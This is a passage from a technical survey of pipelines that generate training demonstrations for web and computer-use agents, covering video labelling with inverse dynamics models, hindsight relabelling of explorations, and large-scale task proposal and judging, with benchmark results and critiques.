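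Xu and colleagues trained text-based agents on 6,000 trajectories and tested them on WebArena, whose self-hosted sites don't appear in the training data. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 3.80% to 10.46%, or from about 31 tasks to 85. Qwen2.5-32B reached 22.40% after training, but the researchers don't report a score for the untrained model, so it is unclear how much the demonstrations contributed. Only the larger model outperformed GPT-4o, which scored 13.10%, though the researchers describe their trained models as outperforming it.

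The 7B student also scored higher than Synatra's student, which reached 6.28%. But Synatra's student started from zero, so its gain was almost as large. The two results don't show that real pages make better training data than invented ones.

Vision-based students improved most clearly at grounding. The ScreenSpot benchmark tests this by giving a model a screenshot and a short instruction and checking whether it points to the right element. On ScreenSpot's web pages, Qwen2-VL-7B improved from 30.7% to 67.4% after training on 10,000 trajectories. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 81.7% on elements with text, and from 25.7% to 51.5% on icons and similar elements. Replays are well suited to teaching grounding because the software records the exact position of everything the agent clicks.

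### Working out actions from a video

Videos can show pages that a replay agent can't access. A person who records a tutorial on cancelling a PayPal payment is logged in to an account that has a payment to cancel. The video shows the real pages in the real order, and the task usually succeeds, because otherwise the author wouldn't have published it. But a video has no list of clicks and no accessibility tree, so it can directly train only agents that work from screenshots, and only after the actions have been identified.

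An inverse dynamics model does this by looking at the screen before and after a change. It estimates

P(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₊₁)

which is the probability of each possible action given the two observations. This is an easier job than a web agent's or a simulator's, since the model sees both screens and only has to fill in what happened between them. If the search box was empty and now contains "HP inkjet fax machine", somebody typed it.

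Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* to train an agent to play Minecraft. They recorded a small amount of play along with the players' key presses and mouse movements, trained an inverse dynamics model on it, and used the model to label a huge number of online videos with actions. An agent trained on the labelled videos, and then trained further, could make diamond tools, which can take a skilled player more than 20 minutes.

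*Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to computer use without any human recordings. Its software visited live web pages, performed actions such as clicking and scrolling, and saved the screens before and after each one. This produced about 600,000 examples in which the action was known. The model trained on them has separate outputs for the type of action (click, release, scroll, type, wait or move), its position on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, and any text the user typed. It represents a drag as a click, a move and a release. The researchers then ran the model on 53,125 YouTube tutorials, at one frame per second, and obtained one trajectory from each.

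*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses two models to identify actions in videos. The first detects when each action starts and ends, for example a click between 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. The second infers the details from that clip, such as the position of the click. Both models were trained on screen recordings with logged mouse and keyboard events. GPT-5 then wrote a reasoning trace for each step, using the screens before and after it and the narration at the time. The pipeline extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos.

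In *TongUI*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) used an existing computer-use agent, UI-TARS, instead of an inverse dynamics model. They transcribed the narration, had a language model divide it into steps, and picked out frames where the screen changed noticeably. They then gave UI-TARS one frame and the description of the step, and recorded the action it proposed. The method also works for illustrated articles, once a model has removed wikiHow's drawings and other pictures that aren't screenshots. If UI-TARS failed to produce a valid action, the pipeline dropped the step and split the trajectory in two, which is one reason most trajectories are only one to three steps long. The dataset has about a million entries, a third of the material before filtering.

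### How often the labels are right

The best evidence on real videos comes from Lu and colleagues, who had reviewers check 500 of their model's actions against the footage. The reviewers judged 65.8% of them correct. At that rate, an average trajectory of 39 steps would contain about 13 wrong actions. The detector also misses some actions. On 23 hours of recordings with known events, it found 70% of the events, and 88% of its detections were real.

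The detector found only 8% of key presses, compared with 76% of clicks, because a key press often leaves no trace on the screen apart from its effect. For example, someone searching for a fax machine types the name and presses Enter, and the results appear. If the detector misses the Enter key, the trajectory goes straight from the typed words to the results page, and a student model trained on it could learn that results appear without pressing Enter.

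Song and colleagues report 91.7% accuracy for their model, compared with 72.3% for UI-TARS, the labeller in Zhang and colleagues' pipeline. But they tested it on 600 further examples from the same automated browsing sessions that supplied the training data. Tutorials show desktop programs, zoom in and out, and cut between scenes, so the model is probably less accurate on them.

They did, however, test directly whether better labels produce better models, by labelling the same videos with both methods and training the same models on the results. On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks on a Linux desktop, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate rose from 27.3% to 31.1% with labels from the inverse dynamics model and fell to 23.8% with labels from UI-TARS. On a Windows benchmark, it rose from 18.1% to 24.0% with the first set of labels and fell to 12.9% with the second. Bad labels can therefore leave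 an agent worse off than no extra training. Training UI-TARS on its own guesses also reinforces whatever mistakes it already makes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had almost no skill to lose, improved from 1.9% to 5.4% even with the worse labels, and to 13.0% with the better ones.

General-purpose models may have made specialised labellers unnecessary. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled only 70.5% of actions correctly in Song and colleagues' test, but Xiong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the newer Gemini 3 Pro in *Video2GUI*. It processes up to four minutes of video at a time and lists the tasks, the actions and the reasons for them. They argue that this captures the purpose of an action better than a model that sees only a brief change. Because the video must be compressed to fit, Gemini then examines full-resolution frames from half a second before the action, during it and half a second after, and marks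 the target in the first frame where it can find it. In a manual check of 200 actions, more than 95% had the right details.

This let Xiong and colleagues work on a far larger scale. They started with the titles and descriptions of 500 million YouTube videos, used small models to narrow them down to 4.16 million good tutorials, and extracted 12.7 million trajectories. The labelling cost about 7.6 cents per sample. They don't define a sample, but if it means a trajectory, the total was close to a million dollars.

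### Cursors and coloured boxes

Even when the labels are correct, a model can learn to find the button by looking for the cursor, which is already there in the frame just before a click. This shortcut fails when the agent is working, because the cursor is still wherever its last action left it. Tutorial makers also often draw red boxes and arrows around the thing to click, which can reveal the answer in the same way.

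Xie, Fei and colleagues (2026) designed the pipeline in *T2T Technical Report* to remove these shortcuts. It rejects a video if coloured boxes appear in at least a quarter of the sampled frames, or if typical highlighting colours cover more than 15% of the picture on average. For each remaining action, it searches backwards for the latest frame in which the layout is the same, the target is visible and the cursor is somewhere else. If none exists, it keeps the original frame and flags it.

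GPT-5.5 identified the actions. The pipeline also handles clicks whose target is missing from the screen. A menu may close at the moment of the click, and a model that must give a position will guess one, such as the top right corner for a close button. The pipeline therefore lets its models answer that the target is absent. It then removes the click but keeps its description in the history so that later steps still make sense. Xie and colleagues don't report testing how much any of these measures helps, and they acknowledge that no one has systematically checked the data by hand.

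### What students gain from videos

Most benchmarks in this area cover the whole computer, not just the browser. The table gives one result for each pipeline, from a test of complete tasks where one exists.

| Pipeline | Data | Student | Benchmark | Score without and with the data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | About 1 million entries, including articles | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35 MiniWoB tasks | 67.7, 72.7 |
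| Song and colleagues | 53,125 trajectories | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OSWorld-Verified | 1.9, 13.0 |
| Lu and colleagues | 1.52 million steps | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OSWorld-Verified | 9.3, 15.8 |
| Xiong and colleagues | 12.7 million trajectories | Mimo-VL-7B | OSWorld | 10.4, 12.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | 45,049 trajectories | Qwen3-VL-8B | AgentNetBench, single steps | 63.6, 65.2 |

The gains aren't comparable because the baselines differ. Song and colleagues started with a model that had no special training in computer use. Lu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues compared against a student model that had already trained on other datasets, including human demonstrations, so their gains measure what videos add to those datasets. Zhang and colleagues compared against a student with a different training set, so their comparison is only rough.

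Videos seem to work best as preparation for training on cleaner data. Lu and colleagues trained on videos first and clean human demonstrations second, reasoning that a model can learn general skills from noisy data and have its errors corrected later. Xiong and colleagues did the same and also tested the video stage alone. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, Mimo-VL-7B scored 16.4% before either stage, 6.0% after the video stage only, 23.3% after the second stage only, and 31.9% after both. Training on twelve million video trajectories made the model worse at completing tasks until the second stage reversed the drop.

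Training on long videos may also help a model keep making progress over more steps. When Lu and colleagues raised the limit from 20 steps to 50, the success rate of the model trained on videos rose from 14.1% to 15.8%, while that of the model trained without them stayed at 9.3%. The gain is only about six tasks on a benchmark of 369, so it needs confirmation.

Xie and colleagues' student model improved mainly at actions other than clicking. On AndroidControl, a test of single steps on phones, its score for scrolling rose from 19.1% to 64.6%, while its score for clicking fell slightly, from 89.5% to 88.6%. Although 62.5% of the trajectories come from the web, they didn't test whether the model could complete a task on a working website.

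### Watching the video at the time of the task

An agent can also use a video without any training, by looking up a tutorial when it receives a task. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* describes a system that finds relevant videos, converts them into trajectories, and chooses which trajectories to show the agent as it works. *Video-as-Experience* (2026) trains a model to watch and listen to a tutorial and write a guide. Its reward depends on how well the guide helps predict the actions a person actually took.

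Song and colleagues tested which information from tutorial videos helps an agent. OpenAI's o3 completed 21.8% of OSWorld-Verified tasks both on its own and with frames from relevant tutorials in its prompt. Adding the labelled actions raised this to 23.0%, and also adding written reasoning for each action raised it to 24.3%.

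## How can exploring a website produce demonstrations of tasks nobody set?

Tutorials cover only the tasks that somebody thought worth explaining. For other tasks, a simple method is to show a language model a site's front page, ask it to write tasks, and have an agent attempt them. Murty and colleagues, who built the NNetNav pipeline, point out two faults in this method. First, the model may write impossible tasks because it hasn't been shown the rest of the site. On a forum, it might propose a plausible task such as replying to the first post in r/callofdutyfans, even if the forum has no such section. Second, the model can refer only to what the front page shows. WebArena's code-hosting site has a contributor called Eric Bailey, but a model can't write a task about his work until it has been shown a page with his name.

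The agent explores the website first, and a model then writes an instruction that fits what the agent did. This is called hindsight labelling. The task should be feasible, since the agent has just done it, and the instruction can mention anything the agent found along the way. Both advantages depend on the model describing the agent's actions correctly.

### Turning mistakes into examples

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. When an agent fails to reach a goal g, a 2017 method called Hindsight Experience Replay replaces g with g′, a goal that the agent's trajectory τ did achieve. The pair (g′, τ) then becomes a successful example. In the fax machine task, clicking "Add to Compare" is a mistake if the customer wants to buy the machine, but it correctly demonstrates how to add a fax machine to the comparison list.

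In the original method, a goal was a state of the environment, so no one had to put it into words. A web agent's goal is a sentence that has to be written. In *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes it after reading the whole trajectory, whereas earlier work had usually captioned only the final observation.

An agent without a task often does things that don't add up to anything, and no instruction will fit them well. BAGEL therefore goes back and forth between instructions and trajectories. A model labels the exploration, an agent attempts the new instruction from scratch, and the model labels that attempt in turn. This continues until a judge accepts an instruction and its trajectory as a match, or until five rounds have passed. After k round trips, the probability of a trajectory τ is

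pₖ(τ) = Σ pₖ₋₁(τ′) · p_label(g′ | τ′) · p_agent(τ | g′)

where the sum runs over every earlier trajectory τ′ and every instruction g′ that the model might give it. A trajectory becomes more common if the model tends to write instructions that lead the agent to it. Suppose half of the first explorations amount to a clear task. Suppose also that a round trip keeps a clear trajectory clear 90% of the time and turns a muddled one into a clear one 60% of the time. The share of clear trajectories then rises from 50% to 75%, then to 82.5%, and levels off near 86%.

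In the BAGEL experiments, Murty and colleagues put the demonstrations in the agent's prompt instead of training on them. On ten hard MiniWoB++ tasks, Google's PaLM 2 scored 46.8 out of 100 without demonstrations, 53.0 with explorations labelled once, and 61.0 with round trips. When the pipeline started from written instructions instead, it scored 52.0 without round trips and 56.0 with them.

Many of the labels were still wrong. When the researchers removed demonstrations that didn't accomplish what their instructions described, the MiniWoB++ score rose by another seven points. The data also lacked variety. Every flight-booking demonstration was for a flight in December, while the test used dates spread more evenly over the year.

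The instructions may not need to match the demonstrated actions closely. On ToolQA, a set of questions that agents answer with databases and other tools, demonstrations raised the score from 40.9 to 42.2. With the instructions swapped among the demonstrations, the score was still 41.4. Some of the benefit therefore came from seeing valid actions, whatever their purpose, although these differences are small.

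### How NNetNav decides when to give up

MiniWoB++ tasks fit on one tiny page, but an agent exploring a real website has far more ways to waste time. If every page had 50 things to click, there would be about 10¹⁷ different sequences of ten clicks, nearly all of them pointless. BAGEL cannot abandon a bad exploration early.

NNetNav does, based on an assumption about language: the beginning of a sensible long task should itself be a sensible shorter task. An agent that is going to buy a fax machine will first have searched for one. If a model can't name a reasonable task for the actions so far, the pipeline ends the episode. The full procedure is:

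1. The pipeline gives the agent a persona, such as an investor who uses a forum about shares. Each WebArena site has 16 types of persona, to make the explorations more varied.
2. The agent explores the site. Its prompt asks it to simulate a task that such a person might perform, using at least 4 actions and at most 40.
3. After each action, a model compares the old page with the new one and describes the change in a sentence or two.
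4. After every fourth action, a labeller reads these descriptions and guesses the instruction that the agent was following.
5. A judge scores how well the descriptions fulfil that instruction, and the pipeline treats the result as a pass or a fail.
6. After a pass, the pipeline saves the instruction and the actions so far as a demonstration, and the agent continues. After a fail, the episode ends.
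7. For each saved demonstration, a model writes a new reasoning trace for every action to fit the instruction.
8. A model adds the final stop action, including an answer if the instruction asks for one.

The same language model does all of these jobs, with a different prompt for each. In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

δₜ = Δ(oₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

ĝ = L(δ₁, …, δₜ)

s(ĝ, δ₁, …, δₜ) = 0 or 1

where δₜ is the description of a change, ĝ is the guessed instruction and s is the verdict. The pages themselves, oₜ and oₜ₊₁, appear only in the first line. If the description says that the fax machine went into the cart when it actually went into the comparison list, the labeller and the judge will both work from the same error. The judge is also fairly lenient. Its prompt allows four points out of five for a task that is more than 70% complete.

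Step 7 solves a problem that AgentTrek seems to have left open. The teacher's reasoning there referred to a tutorial that the student might never see. An exploring agent's reasoning is about its persona and what might be interesting to try, so NNetNav discards it. The replacement makes sense for the student, but it is a justification made up afterwards. If the agent opened the sales page just to explore, the new reasoning might be that this was a good place to look for fax machines.

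Step 8 gives the student practice in ending a task, which Mind2Web's recordings don't provide. The model writes the answer from only the instruction and the last page, so it may have trouble if information it needs, such as a price, was on an earlier page. The judge gives its verdict before the model writes this answer, so the verdict doesn't cover it.

### One episode that survives and one that doesn't

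Stanford HAI's *An Open-Source AI Agent for Doing Tasks on the Web* (2025), an article from the university's AI institute, describes a flight search that grows into a booking. With the individual actions and the last row invented for illustration, the episode might look like this:

| Actions | What the agent does | Guessed instruction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Closes a pop-up, clicks the departure field, types "SFO", picks San Francisco | Search for flights from SFO | Pass |
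| 5–8 | Clicks the destination field, types "BOS", picks Boston, clicks "Search" | Search for flights from SFO to BOS | Pass |
| 9–12 | Sorts by price, selects the first flight, picks a fare, clicks "Book" | Book the cheapest flight | Pass |
| 13–16 | Opens the baggage rules, goes back, opens them again, goes back | Book the cheapest flight and compare baggage rules | Fail |

The pipeline saves three demonstrations, with 4, 8 and 12 actions. Each longer one contains the shorter ones, so 12 different actions become 24 training examples, plus three stop actions. The student learns to type "SFO" under three different instructions. This overlap is useful because many tasks begin the same way, but it also makes the data less varied than you would expect from the number of demonstrations.

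The article illustrates the other outcome with an agent that opens a drop-down menu and then clicks it again to close it. Suppose the agent then scrolls down and back up, so that after four actions the page looks just as it did at the start. The labeller's prompt still requires an instruction, perhaps "View the sorting options", and the judge has to reject it as too trivial a task. If it does, the pipeline saves nothing and the agent doesn't take the other 36 actions.

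Pruning saves a lot of browsing. In Murty and colleagues' tests on WebArena, where the limit was 40 actions, more than 60% of episodes ended within 16. If those episodes would otherwise have reached the limit, pruning avoided at least 36% of the actions. On MiniWoB++, where the limit was 20, 65% of episodes ended after the first four actions, which the researchers attribute to commands that failed to execute.

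The drawback is that good tasks with slow starts can be lost too. An agent might spend its first four actions closing a cookie notice, dismissing an advertisement and scrolling twice, and be stopped before it does anything more interesting.

### What ten thousand demonstrations achieved

The finished dataset has 10,272 demonstrations from 15 live websites and five of WebArena's self-hosted sites. Training on them raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 1.0% to 16.3% on WebArena, and from 4.4% to 35.2% on WebVoyager. Stanford HAI reported in March 2025 that the trained model compared favourably with GPT-4.

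These scores are now outdated, since Lù and Reddy's small Qwen model completed nearly twice as many WebArena tasks before any extra training. *SynWeaver* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 17.26% on WebArena after training on the full NNetNav release. A newer model therefore doesn't seem to benefit much more from the data, though differences in testing make the two results hard to compare.

The demonstrations also came from the same self-hosted sites as the WebArena test, so the student could learn their menus in advance. This is a reasonable use of the method, which needs only access to a site. But the score measures how well an agent can learn a known site, and the student did worse on sites it hadn't trained on.

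### Better tasks or better trajectories?

Exploring first could help by producing better instructions or by producing trajectories that fit their instructions more closely. Murty and colleagues separated these effects in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o mini as the teacher and Llama-3-8B as the student. They trained one student on tasks that the teacher wrote from the front page and then attempted, and another on ordinary NNetNav data. They trained a third on NNetNav's instructions, paired with trajectories from the teacher's fresh attempts at them.

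| Training data | WebArena success rate (%) | WebArena score from a judge (1–5) | MiniWoB++ score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.19 | 28 |
| Instructions written first | 4.2 | 1.28 | 28 |
| NNetNav's instructions, attempted afresh | 6.0 | 1.87 | 36 |
| NNetNav's instructions and trajectories | 7.2 | 2.05 | 48 |

NNetNav's lead over instruction-first data on WebArena is 3.0 points. The accompanying text gives it as 1.2 points, which is NNetNav's lead over the fresh attempts.

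Neither lead is secure. The percentages for individual sites fit a sample of about 100 tasks, not the full benchmark of 812. With a sample that size, the four agents would have completed one, four, six and seven tasks, and a difference of three tasks could easily be luck. The judge's scores are more informative because they count partial progress, and they rank the four agents in the same order.

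Most of the benefit seems to come from the instructions. When the teacher attempted both kinds of task in the ordinary way, replacing front-page tasks with tasks found by exploring raised the judge's score by 0.59. Using the original explorations as demonstrations added only another 0.18. On MiniWoB++, the advantage of using the original explorations looks larger, at 12 points. However, the score without them is reported as 36%, while the eight task scores behind that figure have a mean of about 46%, which would reduce the advantage to two or three points.

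This is a little surprising, because the hindsight trajectories matched their instructions much better. GPT-4o scored them 3.52 out of 5 on average in the WebArena data, compared with 2.44 for the fresh attempts. The student apparently learned a good deal from imperfect attempts at sensible tasks.

The experiment also didn't equalise the amount of data. The researchers allowed 50 instructions or 50 episodes per WebArena site, and an episode typically yields several demonstrations. Some of the benefit attributed to better tasks may therefore come from having more tasks.

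### A model that teaches itself

Murty and colleagues also used Llama-3-8B for every job in the pipeline and then trained the same model on the results. The model explored poorly. Its 1,000 episodes, 200 on each of five sites, produced 302 demonstrations, so about 700 episodes must have produced none.

Even so, its WebArena success rate rose from 1.0% to 5.3%. The rate rose from 3.8% to 15.4% on the shopping site and from zero to 7.1% on the map site, but stayed at zero on the other three. If this test also used about 100 tasks, the model went from completing one task to completing five.

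Self-training can work because it is easier to recognise what a series of clicks has achieved than to plan those clicks. A model that can't work out how to get walking directions may find the right form by chance, read the result, and correctly describe what it has done. Training then links that description to the actions. Part of the gain could also come from practice with the command format, which accounted for much of CodeLlama's improvement in Synatra. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

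### Instructions that wander

Many of NNetNav's instructions are things a user might plausibly want. One is to change the stock status of the Sprite Stasis Ball 65 cm, a product that a model could hardly have predicted from the front page of an administration panel. Others show signs that the agent was exploring without a clear goal. One instruction is to add a hoodie and a television to the catalogue "and then start the process of adding a new customer". Another is to set a forum profile to German and the time zone to Accra, and then view the search results for r/art.

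These instructions may be accurate, and the tasks are feasible, but few people would ask for them, so a student trained on them practices an odd mixture of tasks. BAGEL had a similar problem with questions about scientific papers. Its explorations led to broad questions with descriptive answers, while the test questions required specific numbers, and the agent got none of them right.

Independent episodes also tend to repeat each other. *Go-Browse* (2025) notes that agents in separate NNetNav episodes may keep returning to the same parts of a site and produce similar tasks. More systematic explorers keep track of where they have been. *AutoSurfer* (2026), for instance, explores a site breadth-first, covering the options near the start before going deeper, and expands nested menus as it finds them.

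### Inferring a task from a single click

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OS-Genesis*, explored more simply. Their software chooses what to click by fixed rules and uses GPT-4o only to fill in text fields. It saves each action with screenshots from before and after. GPT-4o then receives one of these records, with a red box around the element acted on, and writes two instructions. The low-level instruction describes the action, for example "click the dropdown to display options". The high-level one describes a larger task that might include the action, such as configuring the application's settings.

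Nobody has performed the larger task yet, so GPT-4o attempts it from the beginning, and the recording of that attempt becomes the demonstration. Hindsight therefore covers only one step. The model has the contents of the drop-down menu, which the front page does not show, but it has to generate the rest without evidence from the site. *SynthAgent* (2025) criticises the pipeline for producing hallucinated tasks in this way. NNetNav avoids most of this risk by labelling only what the agent has done, though its tasks can be no more purposeful than its explorations.

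Since the attempts can fail, GPT-4o scores each one from 1 to 5 for completion and coherence, based on the actions and the last three screenshots. Sun and colleagues don't discard the poor ones. During training, they draw trajectory i with probability

P(τᵢ) = Rᵢ / Σₖ Rₖ

where Rᵢ is its score. If there were only three trajectories, with scores of 5, 3 and 1, training would draw them 56%, 33% and 11% of the time. The argument for this is that an incomplete attempt often contains useful steps. It also means that the student sometimes imitates an attempt that failed completely, and the loss has no way to separate that attempt's good clicks from its bad ones.

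The comparison with front-page tasks is fairer here than in the NNetNav experiment, because both datasets had 1,000 trajectories. For the control dataset, GPT-4o wrote tasks from the opening screen and some examples, then attempted them. The tests used 241 WebArena tasks, one for each template in the benchmark.

| Student | Untrained (%) | Tasks from the opening screen (%) | OS-Genesis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
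| InternVL2-4B | 0.00 | 4.98 | 7.88 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.00 | 4.56 | 9.96 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7.47 | 7.05 | 10.79 |

The leads over the control group are modest, at 7, 13 and 9 tasks, but all three student models show the same pattern. Qwen2-VL-7B, which had already trained on interface data, gained nothing from the front-page tasks. The difference was much larger on AndroidWorld, the benchmark of phone tasks, where the same model reached 17.41% with OS-Genesis and 6.25% with the control data.

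Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt 500 human-written phone tasks and trained students on the results. These students performed worse than students trained on the same number of OS-Genesis trajectories. One explanation they give is that some of the human-written tasks didn't fit the current state of the apps. People who write tasks in advance can make this mistake, as can a model that has seen only the front page.

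### Changing the instruction to fit the mistake

Hindsight labelling also works when the agent did have a task. In *Learn-by-interact*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2025) begin with documentation because it tends to cover what people do with a product. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads a help page, writes three tasks and attempts them. The attempts often go wrong, so the model rewrites the instructions to match what happened.

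In one example, the task was to load a CSV file from Google Drive into BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. At the fourth action, the agent chose Google Cloud Storage as the source instead of Drive. It then found a CSV file there, named the table and created it without correcting the mistake. The agent had failed at the original task, so the model changed the instruction to "Link CSV file in Google Cloud Storage to BigQuery", and the trajectory became a correct demonstration.

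The pipeline also writes instructions for shorter stretches of the same trajectory. The first action opened a dataset named "demo", and the resulting page included its creation date, so this step became the question of when the dataset was created. A trajectory of n actions contains

n(n + 1) / 2

continuous stretches, or 91 for the 13 actions in this example. NNetNav's demonstrations always start at the beginning of an episode, while these can start anywhere. For WebArena, Su and colleagues turned 3,967 trajectories into 32,319 examples, only about eight each, so most of the attempts were probably much shorter than the BigQuery one.

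A trajectory can match its new instruction and still take a clumsy route that a student model shouldn't copy. One agent looking up a cancelled order kept going back and forth between "My Orders" and "View Order". Another clicked through several irrelevant menus before adding up a column of numbers. Su and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro check that each example matched its instruction and took a natural, reasonable route. Both models had to approve an example, and 10,456 of the WebArena examples passed.

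Training on this data raised the WebArena success rate of Codestral-22B, a coding model, from 4.7% to 24.2%. When the pipeline kept the original instructions, the rate rose only to 10.2%. The 14-point difference probably overstates the value of correcting the instructions, because the version without rewriting had only one example per trajectory and therefore much less data. It is still the largest lead over data without hindsight labelling in any of these experiments on WebArena. A large lead makes sense here, since rewriting should help most when the teacher fails often, and the teacher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed only 35.8% of WebArena tasks.

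The source of the original tasks mattered even after rewriting. Su and colleagues compared examples that started from documentation with examples that started from tasks the model had invented from the site. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's WebArena score rose to 39.6% when it could look up 10,000 examples from invented tasks as it worked, and to 48.0% with 10,000 from documentation. The documentation didn't have to be about the website being tested. WebArena's shop is fictional, so the researchers used Amazon's help pages, reasoning that customers of any shop search for products, change orders and check on deliveries.

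## How do pipelines invent tasks and attempt them across thousands of sites?

Murty and colleagues argued that a model that has seen only a site's front page will invent tasks the site can't support. A pipeline can still work if it attempts every task and keeps only the attempts that a judge accepts, as Lù and Reddy's did. This loop of proposing, attempting and judging tasks needs no tutorial or person, so other teams have run it on tens of thousands of live sites.

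Throwing away failures changes the mix of tasks that the student sees. Let p(g) be the share of proposals that ask for task g, and s(g) the probability that an attempt at g ends with the judge's approval. The task's share of the finished data is

p(g) s(g) / Σ p(g′) s(g′)

where the sum runs over every proposed task g′. Suppose half the proposals are simple searches, which pass 40% of the time, and half are flight bookings, which pass 4% of the time. Searches then make up 0.40 / 0.44, or 91%, of the data. The pass rate also sets the price, because each kept demonstration has to cover the cost of the failures.

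### Letting the task change along the way

An agent will fail less often if it can revise its task as it goes. Pahuja, Lu and colleagues (2025) built the Explorer pipeline on this idea. The agent opens a web page and writes a vague task based on what the page shows. After every action, it rewrites the task to fit what it has done and can now see, then chooses the next action for the revised task. On a shopping site, for example, "buy office equipment" might become "find a fax machine" and then "add the HP 640 Inkjet Fax Machine to the cart". At the end, a model summarises the trajectory as one instruction, and a judge checks that the trajectory fulfils it.

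Starting with a vague task and revising it is a compromise between inventing a task and labelling one in hindsight. The vague task gives the agent a direction from the start, whereas NNetNav's explorers got theirs only from their personas. The revisions keep the task within what the site allows.

Pahuja and colleagues made about 175,000 attempts and kept 94,000 of them, or 54%. An attempt cost about $0.15, so a kept trajectory cost

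0.15 × 175,000 / 94,000 = $0.28

or about half the price of an AgentTrek trajectory. The data came from 49,000 web addresses, just under two trajectories for each. Students trained on them improved on MiniWoB++ and on versions of Mind2Web.

### Screening a million addresses

*Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) presents InSTA, a pipeline designed to cover as many sites as possible. It starts with the million highest-ranked sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A language model screens each site and writes a task for it in a single step, using only the site's address.

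The model is instructed to answer "N/A" if a site has adult or harmful content, requires an account, or is meant for programs rather than people, such as an address for exchanging data. It should also skip a site when in doubt. Otherwise, it writes a realistic task of at most 20 words, such as comparing the prices of two Nikon cameras on Nikon's site. The task must not require a login, outside knowledge or any change to what Trabucco and colleagues call "the state of the web". Llama 3.1 70B could process 20 addresses a second on 16 GPUs, so a million took 14 hours. The screening removed 85% of them, leaving 150,000.

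Trabucco and colleagues tested the screening on 100 addresses, half of them unsuitable. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 97 correctly, compared with 75 for human annotators who also saw only the address. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini missed one unsuitable site and rejected two good ones. Llama missed none but rejected 15 good ones, while people missed eight and rejected 17. When there are plenty of sites to spare, rejecting a good site does less harm than accepting an unsuitable one. But 50 unsuitable sites are too few to reveal a small miss rate, and even a small rate matters across a million sites. If 850,000 of them were unsuitable, Gemini's rate of one miss in 50 would let 17,000 through.

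To measure feasibility, workers tried to carry out the generated tasks on 100 other sites and reported whether they could finish. They finished 89% of Gemini's tasks and 75% of Llama's, but only 54% of the tasks that human annotators had written. The human-written tasks were about as feasible as the models' on popular sites, but on obscure sites only 40% were feasible, compared with over 80% of the models' tasks. Trabucco and colleagues attribute this gap to the annotators' unfamiliarity with the obscure sites. The models may also have scored higher because they proposed easy tasks, such as viewing the latest fabric designs by the Timorous Beasties studio on the studio's own website.

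An agent then attempts each task, and a judge outputs a confidence score from 0 to 1 that the agent succeeded. The judge was right 82.6% of the time overall and 93.1% when it was most confident. In the first version of the project, Llama 3.1 70B completed 16.7% of the tasks, or about 25,000, counting only those with a confidence score of 1. When human demonstrations were scarce, adding InSTA's data improved step accuracy on Mind2Web by up to 89.5% in relative terms.

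### A student that outscored its teacher

In the later version of the project, the teacher was Qwen3-235B, and a separate copy of it was the judge. *Generated Data for Training Web Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the judge passed about 10,500 tasks with full confidence, equal to 7% of the sites. The project used these tasks to train Qwen3-1.7B, which is less than a hundredth of the teacher's size.

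The test consisted of 3,000 generated tasks on 3,000 sites. The student's success rate rose from 11.5% to 56.9%, which was higher than the teacher's, according to the abstract of *InSTA*. It was 94.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, which must therefore have been about 60%.

A student can surpass its teacher in this way because the filter removes the teacher's failures, so the student imitates only successful attempts. The choice of judge may also have raised the 56.9% score. Qwen3-235B gave that score and had also selected the training data, so the student may have learned what that judge tends to accept. When three other models judged the results, the trained student still scored much higher than the untrained one, but its ranking against larger models depended on the judge. Three of the four judges placed the student above two of the three large models on the generated tasks, but only two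 of the four did so on WebVoyager.

### Mapping one site thoroughly

With one or two tasks per site, a pipeline covers very little of what each site can do. *Go-Browse*, by Gandhi and Neubig, goes to the other extreme and works through a few sites page by page. It treats a site as a graph, where each node is a page address and each edge is a trajectory that leads from one page to another. The pages that it has found but not yet explored form a list called the frontier. For each page on the frontier, the pipeline does the following:

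1. An agent clicks around from the page and proposes tasks that involve reaching its neighbours.
2. Other agents explore the page itself and propose tasks that a user might do there.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempts each task up to three times, and a judge based on GPT-4o checks the attempts. If none succeeds, the pipeline drops the task.
4. Any new page that a successful attempt reaches joins the frontier.
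5. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B each attempt the remaining tasks four more times, twice from the page where the task arose and twice from the site's front page.

The third step checks whether tasks are feasible, but the result also depends on the checker's skill. A task passes if Claude completes it at least once in three attempts. A task that Claude completes 40% of the time therefore passes with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, while an equally feasible task that Claude completes 10% of the time passes with probability 27%. The check removed 403 tasks, which saved about 3,200 attempts in the fifth step.

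Starting on the right page helps weaker models because they don't have to find it first. This helped most for pages deep in a site. Qwen2.5-7B, which Gandhi and Neubig later trained, produced 29.5% of the successful trajectories.

The frontier also makes the data more varied. In a separate test with 30 tasks per site, the agents visited 183 different addresses when all of a site's tasks came from one page, and 260 when they came from 15 pages, with two tasks per page.

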